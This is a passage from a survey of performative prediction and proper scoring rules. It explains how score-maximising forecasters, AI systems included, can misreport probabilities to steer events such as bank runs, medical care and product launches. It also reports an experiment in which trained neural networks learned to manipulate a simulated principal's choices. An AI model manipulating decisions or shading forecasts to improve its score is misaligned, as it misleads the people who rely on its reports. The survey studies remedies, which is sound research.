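Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the reaction was continuous. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) continued their research with a standard model of an economy under uncertainty, in which people trade and prices balance supply and demand. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. This is a more serious problem for the theorem than the pandemic example, because the forecast can fail without a rule designed to make it fail.

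By then much of economics had moved in the other direction. In 1961 John Muth proposed the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's expectations agree with the predictions of the relevant economic theory. According to Polakow and colleagues, Muth built on the 1954 proofs, and later economists made it a standard assumption that forecasts and reactions are consistent with each other. Polakow and colleagues add that the original papers had shown only that this was possible, and that Modigliani and Simon both viewed rational expectations negatively.

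Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters have to know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe them. Suppose Simon's pollster expects a bandwagon effect of a = 0.4 and publishes 53.3%, but only half as many voters respond as she expected. The candidate then gets 52.7%, whereas a forecast of 52.5% would have been correct. The error is small because the reaction is mild. With a reaction as steep as the government's in the pandemic example, a slight misjudgment could make the forecast completely wrong.

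### More than one correct forecast

Palacio-Vera distinguishes two kinds of people, hermits and trackers. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think will be busy. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run.

If a higher forecast always makes the event less likely, the graph of f slopes downwards and can cross the upward-sloping diagonal, where forecasts are correct, at most once. If the reaction is also continuous, the graph must cross it. So in the self-defeating case that worried Morgenstern, exactly one forecast is correct, and a forecaster who wants to be honest must report it.

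Among trackers, the graph slopes upwards and may meet the diagonal several times. Suppose the chance of a run on the analyst's bank is 5% if she reports 0.3 or less and 95% if she reports 0.7 or more, and rises in a straight line between those reports. She then has three correct forecasts: 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, there is a continuous range of correct forecasts.

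Even if the analyst knows everything about the bank and its depositors, she still has to decide which of the three numbers to print. The bank will probably survive if she prints 0.05 and fail if she prints 0.95. Either report would be honest, because she would believe it as she announced it. If she prints 0.05 because she wants the bank to survive, her preference about the outcome has determined her report without making it dishonest. She could instead adopt a rule, such as starting from her private forecast and correcting it until it stops changing. That would lead her to 0.05 from any starting point below 0.5 and to 0.95 from any above it. But she would have to choose the rule, and Brouwer's theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

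The theorem also does not show that a forecaster who wants a high score would report a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction functions have exactly one fixed point, but a different report has a higher expected score.

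## Proofs about the best-scoring report when reports change the event

A forecaster may know of a report that would still be correct once announced, yet prefer another because it scores better. Oesterheld and colleagues work out when this happens. Their forecaster, who may be a person or an AI system, knows the reaction function f, which gives her credence f(p) in the event if she reports p. Her expected score is then S(p, f(p)), the average score of a report of p when the event has probability f(p). The score-maximising report is the p that maximises S(p, f(p)).

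### Giving up accuracy for predictability

Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p after a report of p. Raising the report by 10 percentage points makes the event 3 points more likely. The only fixed point is 0.6, because 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.6.

With a fixed credence q, the expected Brier loss was q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Since her credence is now f(p), the loss becomes

f(p)[1 − f(p)] + [p − f(p)]² = 0.42 − 0.54p + 0.4p².

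The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.54/0.8 = 0.675, not at 0.6. The table splits this loss into the event's unpredictability, f(p)[1 − f(p)], and the penalty for inaccuracy, [p − f(p)]².

| Report | Probability after the report | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.6000 | 0.2400 | 0.0000 | 0.2400 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.2350 | 0.0028 | 0.2378 |
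| 0.750 | 0.6450 | 0.2290 | 0.0110 | 0.2400 |

When the forecaster reports 0.675, she knows that the true probability will be 0.6225. She loses 0.0028 through inaccuracy but gains 0.0050 because her report makes the event more predictable.

A slight exaggeration improves her expected score here because the inaccuracy penalty is the square of the gap between her report and the event's probability. If she moves her report from 0.60 to 0.61, the penalty is only about 0.00005. The event becomes 0.3 percentage points more likely, which reduces its unpredictability by about 0.0006, twelve times the penalty.

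### The size of the misreport

The same trade-off exists for any smooth proper rule. Setting the derivative of S(p, f(p)) to zero shows that a best report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p),

where G is the rule's convex curve. The left side is the misreport, the gap between what she says and what she believes. On the right, f′(p) is her influence, the rate at which the event's probability changes with her report. G′(p) is the stake that her report creates, and G″(p) is the curvature of G, which determines how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. She misreports more when she has more influence or a larger stake, and less when the penalty is steeper.

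For the Brier rule, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½. In the example, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, the gap between 0.675 and 0.6225.

If a higher report makes the event less likely, f′(p) is negative and the forecaster understates the probability instead. For example, if f(p) = 0.78 − 0.3p, the fixed point is again 0.6, but her best report is about 0.581, which raises the event's probability to about 0.606. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) derives a similar formula for a forecaster whose report also earns her an outside benefit. Her misreport equals the slope of that benefit divided by the curvature of the score.

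### When the only correct forecast does not score best

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, the only correct forecast can score lower than another report. They pick a probability strictly between 0 and 1 and construct a reaction function f around it. They start with f(p) = p, which means that the public reacts to any report by making it correct. Since G is strictly convex, some reports then score higher than the chosen probability. Next they shift f slightly towards the chosen probability, which makes it the only fixed point and so the only correct report. If the shift is small enough, expected scores hardly change, so one of those other reports still scores higher.

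For example, let f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p. The only correct forecast is 0.5, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A report of 0.9 makes the probability 0.86 and has an expected loss of 0.122. A report of 1 makes the probability 0.95 and lowers the expected loss further, to 0.05.

In this example, the correct forecast has the highest expected loss of any report. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that this can happen to perfectly calibrated forecasts in general. It also shows that a learning algorithm that may randomise can find forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests however people react. Perdomo concludes that calibration is achievable but often undesirable, because a forecaster can predict better by steering events. That is a fair criticism of calibration as the only goal, but someone who reads a forecast to find out how likely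 a bank run is has little use for a better score that the forecaster achieved by causing the run.

The result leaves open whether a rule can work for a particular reaction function. In the first example, the newspaper could subtract 0.2 points from the forecaster's score whenever the event happens. At a report of 0.6, the Brier rule gives her 0.2 points more if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the deduction cancels that difference and makes 0.6 her best report. Unlike the bonus for rain, this deduction changes her best report, but to set the right amount, the newspaper would already have to know that the correct forecast was 0.6.

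A second theorem addresses how common the problem is. By the formula for the misreport, a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best report only if f′(p) = 0 or G′(p) = 0. That is, either the forecaster's influence or her stake must be zero at that report, and under the Brier rule her stake is zero only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, the probability that a fixed point meets either condition is zero.

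The theorem depends on what counts as drawing at random. Its assumptions rule out any distribution with a positive chance that the report has no effect, as with the fruit grower's frost. The theorem covers only reports strictly between 0 and 1, and it doesn't imply that the misreports are large. If f had a slope of 0.001, the best report would almost never be exactly correct, but it would be within 0.0005 of the true probability under the Brier rule.

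### Limits on the error

To bound the error, let L be the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign. It is the most by which a one-point change in the report can change the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the gap between the best report and the true probability is at most

L × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

This is at most L/2 under the Brier rule and about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. If the newspaper knows that L is at most 0.1, it can trust a score-maximising forecaster's report to within 5 percentage points under the Brier rule and 2.2 under the logarithmic rule.

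When L is below 1, f has exactly one fixed point p*, and the best report's distance from p* is at most the bound on the gap divided by 1 − L. The true probability is at most L times as far from p* as the report is, so the gap between them is at least 1 − L times the report's distance from p*. In the first example, dividing the gap of 0.0525 by 0.7 gives 0.075, the distance from 0.6 to 0.675.

As L approaches 1, this limit becomes useless. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a reaction function that stays just above the report p, at 0.024 + 0.97p, until both reach 0.8, and then stays at 0.8. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the forecaster reports 0 instead, the event's probability falls to 0.024, and her expected loss is also 0.024. Her best report is therefore 0, which is off by only 0.024 but makes the event much less likely than the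 correct forecast would.

The bounds also require f to have no jumps. In the pandemic example, which has no correct forecast, the best report under the Brier rule is 0.5. The outbreak is then certain, so the forecast is off by 0.5 and the loss is 0.25.

### Simulated errors

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated the best reports under the Brier rule for many simple reaction functions. For two outcomes, they used straight lines with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest error equalled the theoretical limit of L/2. With a slope of 0.3, for example, moving the fixed point from 0.6 to about 0.79 would make the best report 1, although the event's probability would then be only 0.85.

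For slopes above 0.5, the loss curve bends the other way and the best report is always 0 or 1. As the slope rises further, the largest error shrinks because the public does more to make these extreme forecasts come true, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much a forecaster has manipulated an event.

For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best report for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The average straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The median error was equivalent to about 5 points, and a quarter of the errors were at least 10 points. On average, the best report was further from the fixed point than from the truth, by the equivalent of about 11 points.

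The errors were usually far below the limit based on L alone. They depended more on how uneven the fixed point's probabilities were than on how strongly the report affected events. The publics were randomly generated, and many responded strongly to forecasts, so these figures don't show how large the errors would be with real readers. They do show that errors of several points can occur without a contrived reaction function.

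### The bank run

With several fixed points, the forecaster's score also gives her preferences among correct forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, the reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. We can calculate how each would score under the Brier rule, along with the best low report and a report that a run is certain.

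| Report | Probability of a run after the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Among the correct forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the best score. A forecaster who restricted herself to honest reports and cared only about her score would be indifferent between reporting 0.1, which would probably save the bank, and 0.9, which would probably ruin it. If she considers every possible report, the best is 1. Depositors react so strongly to hearing that a run is certain that its probability becomes 0.946, and her expected loss is 0.054, lower than for any correct forecast.

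Under the logarithmic rule, she would not report 1, because her loss would be infinite if the bank survived. But her best report would still be about 0.97, which would make the probability of a run about 0.94.

A run is the more predictable result she can bring about, so a preference for high scores can lead her to cause one even if she doesn't want the bank to fail. With a different reaction function, the same preference would lead her to reassure depositors.

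Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the middle of three fixed points never scores best under any strictly proper rule. This is because an honest forecaster's expected score at a fixed point is the value of G at that point, and a convex function is highest at one end of any range. For rules that treat the two outcomes alike, such as the Brier rule, the fixed point furthest from 0.5 scores best.

### Tuning the rule

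The misreport is proportional to G′(p)/G″(p), so a rule that keeps this ratio small everywhere would keep the forecaster close to the truth. Multiplying all her payments by ten would not help, because it multiplies both G′ and G″ by ten. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule with G′(p) = e^(Kp), for which the ratio is 1/K at every report. The principal can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a large enough K.

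For the example with f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, the best reports under three rules are as follows.

| Rule | Best report | Probability after the report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.6750 | 0.6225 | 0.0525 |
| Logarithmic | 0.6657 | 0.6197 | 0.0460 |
| Exponential, K = 30 | 0.6143 | 0.6043 | 0.0100 |

If readers ignored the forecaster, her best report under all three rules would be her credence. When her report influences them, switching from one strictly proper rule to another changes the number she gives, even though her evidence about the event and her readers stays the same, so her report is a choice despite the rule being strictly proper.

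The exponential rule has a serious practical flaw. The penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kp), so with K = 30 it is about 150 times as large for a credence of 2/3 as for a credence of ½, and about 26 billion times as large for 0.9 as for 0.1. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to predict well only for events with high probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any rule that guarantees small errors for two outcomes, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

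The forecaster also isn't neutral under the exponential rule, because it always gives her a stake in the event happening. Among several fixed points, the rule therefore favours the highest, which for the bank means a run. The mirror-image rule favours the lowest, so whoever chooses between the two rules influences whether the bank survives.

With three outcomes, tuning no longer works. The possible reports form a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. Each contour line on the bowl connects reports that would earn an honest forecaster the same score. The exponential rule works for two outcomes because there is only one direction to misreport in, and the bowl bends sharply in that direction relative to its slope. In a triangle, the forecaster can also move her report sideways along a contour, and the public's reaction may shift the true probabilities uphill, where scores are better.

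To deter her, the bowl would also have to bend sharply along the contour, relative to its slope, so the contour itself would have to curve tightly. But a contour that surrounds a fixed-size circle in the middle of the triangle can't curve tightly all the way round. Where it is fairly straight, she loses little of her score by moving along it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that for any given L there is some error that no proper rule can prevent. The minimum error they establish is about 1.3% of L when L is small, though the true minimum may be larger.

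Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for a broader class of forecasts, including those made separately for each action that someone might take. They propose penalising the forecaster only for [p − f(p)]², which is zero at every fixed point and gives no credit for making the event more predictable. The principal can't observe f(p), but she can estimate it if the same report produces several independent outcomes. If the event happens in a share s of n such cases, the estimated penalty is

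(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in s, so the estimate is right on average even when n is only 2. This could work for a risk score that a hospital gives to many similar patients, but not for a single bank, which either suffers a run after the forecast or doesn't. The method also leaves the forecaster indifferent among fixed points, so she must choose which one to report on some basis other than her score.

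### Audits

Another possible remedy is to audit how the forecaster arrived at her number. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this with a penalty c for a forecaster who fails the audit. In one version of the model, the report moves the event's probability part of the way from its original value towards the reported value. If the original probability is 0.6 and the report moves it 0.3 of the way, a report of p makes the probability 0.42 + 0.3p, the same reaction function as before.

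The chance of failing the audit grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. If it equals the square of that distance, the best report under the Brier rule is

0.6 + 0.06/(0.8 + 2c).

Without audits this is 0.675. It is 0.621 if the penalty for failing an audit equals the worst possible Brier loss (c = 1), and 0.603 if the penalty is ten times as large.

The best report never quite reaches the honest 0.6, however large the audit penalty. Near the honest report, the expected penalty is proportional to the square of the misreport, while the gain from making the event more predictable is proportional to the misreport itself, so the gain from a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the penalty. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

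Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and relying on the audit alone. The forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable, and her best report is the original probability. But the scoring rule no longer has any effect, and the audit must be more likely to fail her the further her report is from the true probability. As Chan acknowledges, this assumes some knowledge of the true probability, and it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm for failing.

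Chan's definition of manipulation also has a problem. In a second version of the model, extreme forecasts pull the event's probability towards 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the candidate's original chance is 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the candidate's chance falls to about 0.64. Chan treats 0.9 as the report a good rule should encourage, although the forecaster knows it will be wrong once she announces it. An audit against the original probability would penalise her for reporting a fixed point.

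### What the forecaster has to know and want

These proofs assume that the forecaster knows f, but she doesn't need to know exactly how readers will react. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if she is unsure, she can average over the possibilities and use the average as f. Her best report then depends on how she expects readers to react, so if she overestimates her influence, she may exaggerate for no benefit.

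A stronger assumption is that she optimises through f, counting the change in the event as part of what her report achieves. A forecaster could know that readers react and still ignore this when choosing her report. If she only adjusts her report to match the event's current probability, she can settle only at a fixed point. Some methods of training AI systems work this way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of machine-learning research on the subject, notes that fixed points are easier to find than the best-scoring ones, because the main algorithms for finding them only have to retrain the model.

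The proofs also assume that she cares only about her score. In the bank example, even a small stake in the outcome would change the result. Suppose a newspaper deducts $1,000 times her Brier loss from her fee. Reporting that a run is certain costs her $54 on average, and the best low report costs her $78. But the first report makes a run about 86 percentage points more likely than the second does, so if she stood to lose $30 in a run, she would do better with the low report.

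## Proofs about forecasts that decide which action is taken

Bank depositors react to a forecast directly, but many forecasts affect events only through one decision-maker. For example, a company that plans to launch one of two products might ask an analyst for conditional forecasts, one for each product, as the government could in the pandemic example. Her report can't change the probability that a given product succeeds once launched, so McCarthy's assumption seems to hold again. But her report can change which product the company launches, and the company can only score the forecast for that one.

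### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose the analyst believes that product A would succeed with probability 0.6 and product B with probability 0.1. The company launches the product with the higher forecast and scores that forecast with the Brier rule. If she reports honestly, the company launches A and her expected loss is 0.24. If she reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the company launches B. Her expected loss is then 0.09, although the company's chance of success has fallen from 60% to 10%. Her dishonest forecast for A is never scored because A is not launched.

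In the previous section, the penalty for inaccuracy limited how far a forecaster would misreport. Here she faces no penalty, because her forecast for B is honest and the company never tests her forecast for A. With two products, the lie raises her expected score whenever their chances of success add up to less than 1. If B's chance were 0.45, honesty would be best, because A would be both the better product and the more predictable one.

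*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. In an intensive care unit, 90% of one type of patient die without extra care and 20% die with it. If a forecaster reports these probabilities, the unit provides the care and her expected Brier loss is 0.16. If she instead claims that the care would raise the death rate above 90%, the unit withholds it and her expected loss is 0.09. Preferring a better score therefore gives her a reason to make the false claim, even if she doesn't want anyone to die.

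A correct conditional forecast does at least always exist, provided that the report affects the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary if we assume nothing more about how people react. For example, if customers also read the analyst's forecasts and avoid products she calls weak, they might react in a way that leaves no correct forecast, even conditional on launch.

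### Othman and Sandholm's results

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 by studying a principal who always takes the action with the best forecast, a decision rule they called the max rule. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike gives an expert good incentives under the max rule, even if good incentives require only that honesty be strictly best for the action taken and no worse than lying for the others. Under such a scoring rule, an honest forecast of certain failure scores as high as an honest forecast of certain success, and both score higher than an honest forecast of a 0.6 chance of success, so an expert who wants a high score will prefer an action that is sure to fail over one that will probably succeed.

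Their criticism also applies to decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market has one prediction market for each action, and the organiser cancels all trades on actions the principal doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can profit from lying. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, and the market's estimate of the chance of a profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

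If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. But if she also lowers the wind forecast to zero, the company invests in solar, and under the Brier rule she expects to earn 1/9 for correcting the solar forecast. Since each trader pays the score of the previous forecast, she gains nothing from an outcome being predictable. She gains most when the company takes the action the market was most wrong about.

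No payment can give an expert a positive reason to be honest about an action the principal will certainly not take. Chen and colleagues prove this by imagining two experts who disagree only about that action. Any report would earn both experts the same expected payment, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

The difficulty arises only when the outcomes of untaken actions remain hidden. For example, a company that doesn't launch product A never finds out whether it would have sold. *Beyond Self-Resolution* considers the easier case in which the principal can score a recommendation against an outcome she observes whether or not she follows the advice, as when someone who ignores advice to carry an umbrella still finds out whether it rained.

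### Taking every action with some probability

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the principal to take every action with some positive probability and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company launches the product with the better forecast with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If the analyst is honest, her expected loss is

0.95 × (loss on A / 0.95) + 0.05 × (loss on B / 0.05) = loss on A + loss on B.

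The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same payment as if the company had launched both products and scored both forecasts. If she reports honestly, her expected loss is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If she calls A hopeless, the company will probably launch B, but her expected loss rises to 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69. She can still influence the launch by misreporting, but this no longer improves her expected score.

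Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if he might grade any of them and gives more weight to those he is less likely to pick. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market makes honesty strictly best only if it likewise gives every action some chance of being chosen and gives more weight to the scores for less likely actions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how people could take part in such a market by buying and selling securities. Traders' expected payoffs are the same as under the scoring rule, though the actual payoffs may be spread differently.

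To keep the analyst honest, the company sometimes launches the product it believes is worse, which lowers its chance of success in the example from 60% to 57.5%. Launching the worse product less often would make this drop smaller but increase the analyst's possible losses. If B succeeds after she gave it a probability of 0.1, her loss is 0.81/0.05 = 16.2. If the company launched the worse product only once in a thousand times, her loss would be 810. A risk-averse analyst would have reason to misstate her probabilities to avoid such losses.

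The company also has to keep its promise to randomise even after hearing that B will probably fail. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions at random and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each action. In machine learning, choosing actions with very small probabilities would also require very large amounts of training data.

### Randomising without correcting the score

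Choosing the action at random does not restore the incentive to forecast honestly unless the principal also divides the score by the probability of choosing that action. Boeken and colleagues show this with an unusual decision rule and two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. The principal takes the worse action only if its forecast is at least 0.4 and the forecast for the better action is at most 0.4.

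If the forecaster is honest, the principal takes the better action and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she reports 0.4 for both actions, the principal takes the less promising one and her expected loss is 0.21. This time her forecast is off by 15 percentage points even for the action taken. If the principal instead picks an action at random a third of the time, the false report still has a lower expected loss, 0.22 against 0.24 for the honest report.

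The decision rule is contrived, but Boeken and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* to prove a general impossibility theorem. For any ordinary scoring rule, which uses only the outcome and the forecast for the action taken, some way of turning forecasts into actions rewards a false forecast about that action. The paper explains that such a scoring rule can't guarantee correct forecasts if it makes some probabilities easier to forecast than others. A principal therefore has to restrict her decision rule or use more information in the score.

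One of their two remedies is the penalty from the previous section, which uses repeated cases to estimate the forecaster's inaccuracy alone. For conditional forecasts, the principal needs at least two cases for each action she takes, but she doesn't need to randomise or know the probabilities of her own choices. The analyst who calls A hopeless and tells the truth about B still has an expected penalty of zero, the same as if she were completely honest, so the penalty removes her incentive to lie about A without giving her one to be honest.

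### Paying the forecaster in shares

The company can instead give the analyst an interest in making the right choice. Suppose it adds a bonus of 1 to her Brier score if the launched product succeeds. When the product has a probability q of success, her expected score for an honest forecast is

q − q(1 − q) = q².

This is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so she does best to report 0.6 for A and have the company launch it. The bonus in effect gives her a share in the product's success, so, as with the engineer who might have sabotaged a release, she never gains from failure.

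Othman and Sandholm characterised rules of this kind for actions that either succeed or fail, and Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the theory to any number of outcomes. In their model, the expert recommends an action and predicts its results, and the principal always follows the recommendation. They prove that a rule makes honesty optimal only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. The shares make her want the best action, and the price at which she stops buying reveals what she expects the project to earn.

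The project's expected value, or more exactly the principal's expected utility, is also the only thing about its results that such a rule can reward the expert for reporting honestly. Suppose one project has an even chance of earning $100 or nothing, and another earns $50 for certain. If a rule paid the expert more for an honest forecast of one of these projects, it would still pay her more if that project earned slightly less, and she would then recommend the worse project. To avoid this, the rule has to pay the same for both, so it can't reward her for reporting how risky the recommended project is.

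If the principal consults several experts, each of whom might know something that changes the decision, the same restrictions apply to all of them. No expert may profit from the project's failure, which rules out the short-selling that ordinary markets allow. The principal also can't pay experts according to how much their evidence changed her beliefs. An expert whose evidence proves useless may still expect a positive payment.

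Boeken and colleagues' other remedy relaxes these limits when the principal knows that no two actions are nearly equal in value. Suppose the choice is between the even chance of $100 and a certain $30, and the principal knows only that the ventures differ by more than $10 in expected value. She can give the expert one point for each dollar earned and up to 10 points for accuracy. An honest forecast earns an average of 7.5 accuracy points for the risky venture and 10 for the certain one. The expert therefore expects 57.5 points for recommending the risky venture and 40 for recommending the certain one, and also has a reason to report the risk honestly. If the certain venture earned $49, the expected values would differ by only $1, and the expert would wrongly recommend the certain venture because doing so would bring 59 points.

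Under these results, a forecaster whose pay depends on her forecasts can rarely be disinterested. A flat fee gives her no stake in the project, but also no reason to be accurate. If the principal will follow her advice and wants to reward her for a good forecast, she must share in the project's success, by Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem. McCarthy's weatherman had a similar stake, since he in effect bought the client's business. Such an expert's honesty depends on how well her pay matches the principal's aims. If a company cares about both sales and safety but pays her according to sales, she will recommend the product that sells best.

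Hudson points out that people often can't specify what they value well enough to use such a payment, and that some outcomes may change what they value or their ability to report it. The proofs also assume that the expert cares which action the principal takes only because it affects her pay. Boutilier, and separately Lovén and Tarkoma, study experts who care for other reasons too.

### Making forecasters compete

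Hudson's solution requires at least two forecasters, but the principal does not have to state any preferences. Each forecaster's reward is her own score for the action taken minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. In the simplest version, the principal believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best under those forecasts.

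Suppose the company asks two analysts about products A and B. If both are honest, the company launches A and each receives a net score of zero. Neither can gain by steering the company towards the more predictable B, because this would improve both analysts' scores equally.

Joint lies are also unstable, because either analyst can gain by telling the truth. If both give A no chance, the company launches B and each again receives zero. But if one reported A's true chance of 0.6, the company would launch A. Her expected Brier loss would be 0.24 and her rival's 0.60, so she would gain 0.36. If both instead exaggerate B's chance to 0.9, either could report the true 0.1. The company would still launch B because of the other's forecast, and she would gain 0.64.

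Hudson proves that when the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing only her own report, the principal takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities. The forecasts for that action are also honest. A further theorem shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident when developers train AI systems to make such forecasts.

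The analysts still have only a weak incentive to be honest about products the company doesn't launch. The company could strengthen it by launching a product on which they disagree whenever there is one. But then even a slight error in one forecast could lead it to launch a bad product. Hudson also shows that the company can get honest forecasts for all the actions it would be willing to take by randomising among only those actions. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this doesn't require it to risk a catastrophic action.

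The main theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one analyst knew more about solar energy than her rival, she would expect to outscore him whenever the company invested in solar, so she would have a reason to steer it toward solar. This is much like the incentive that spoiled Hanson's decision market. The proof also assumes that the analysts care only about their scores. If both wanted the company to launch B for reasons of their own, they could both report that A was hopeless without lowering either one's score.

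Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a test with small neural networks in a simulated decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take actions whose predicted results she liked. Hudson trained the networks to predict the outcome and deliberately let the training reward them for influencing the principal's choice.

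Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the principal took, because their predictions steered her towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. Hudson compared them with models trained on a zero-sum score, either against a copy of themselves or with two predictions from the same network, randomly switching off parts of it to make the predictions differ. In both cases, accuracy across all actions kept improving and the principal ended up better off.

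Hudson also retrained models that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competition between two different predictions removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training without a reward for influencing the principal's choice. Competition against an identical copy did no better than training without that reward. Hudson suggests that different predictions helped because the principal then tried a wider range of actions.

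The results suggest that the method can still work when forecasters disagree somewhat, although the theorems assume that they agree. But both predictions came from a single network, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one forecaster had important information that the other lacked.

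## Telling a preference for scores from a preference for outcomes

In most of the proofs so far, the forecaster cares only about her score. If she also cares whether the event happens, she may have a second reason to change her report, and an observer who sees only the reported probability can't easily tell which motive produced it.

### A forecaster with both preferences

Suppose a forecaster wants to minimise

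Brier loss + k × (probability of the event).

The number k measures her outcome preference in points of Brier loss. If k is 0.2, she would accept an extra loss of 0.02 to make the event 10 percentage points less likely. If k is negative, she wants the event to happen, and if k is zero, she cares only about her score.

When her report has no effect on the event, its probability is her credence q, and she minimises

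q(1 − q) + (p − q)² + kq.

Only the middle term depends on her report p, so a risk-neutral forecaster reports q whatever the value of k, as with the bonus for rain. Years of honest weather forecasts are therefore no evidence that a forecaster lacks preferences about outcomes, or that she would be honest when forecasting a bank run.

Now let her report affect the event, using the earlier reaction function f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p. She minimises

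0.42 − 0.54p + 0.4p² + k(0.42 + 0.3p),

and her best report is (0.54 − 0.3k)/0.8.

| k | Best report | Probability after the report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.750 | 0.6450 | +0.1050 |
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.6225 | +0.0525 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.6000 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.5775 | −0.0525 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.5100 | −0.2100 |

When k is 0.2, her report is exactly right because two distortions cancel. Her score preference gives her a reason to exaggerate, and her dislike of the event gives her a reason to understate. Anyone who checked this forecast against outcomes in many similar cases would find it perfectly calibrated and might conclude that she simply states her credence.

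The cancellation depends on the size of the payments. If the newspaper multiplied them all by ten, her dislike of the event would matter a tenth as much relative to her score, and k would in effect fall to 0.02. The larger payments would make her less accurate, because she would report 0.6675 when the true probability was about 0.62. The cancellation also depends on where the fixed point is. With f(p) = 0.56 + 0.3p, the correct forecast is 0.8, but the same forecaster with k = 0.2 would report 0.95, and the true probability would be 0.845. Accurate reports on several events with different probabilities are therefore harder to explain by cancellation than a single accurate report.

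### Compensating an expert for her interest in a decision

A principal who knows what a forecaster wants can adjust the forecaster's pay to offset it. Boutilier works out how to do this when the forecaster can't affect the event but cares about the decision that follows from her forecast. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or hire a banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

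Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the forecast probability of rain is above 0.4, and the forecaster values the booking as much as a 0.05 reduction in her Brier loss. Her credence in rain is 0.3. Reporting slightly more than 0.4 secures the booking and raises her expected Brier loss by only about 0.01. She would exaggerate in this way for any credence between about 0.18 and 0.4.

The mayor can restore honesty by deducting 0.05 from her score whenever he hires the hall. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper scoring rule minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal his threshold in advance, because he can promise to deduct whatever benefit she gets from his decision. Without the deduction, keeping the threshold secret would weaken her incentive to exaggerate but not remove it.

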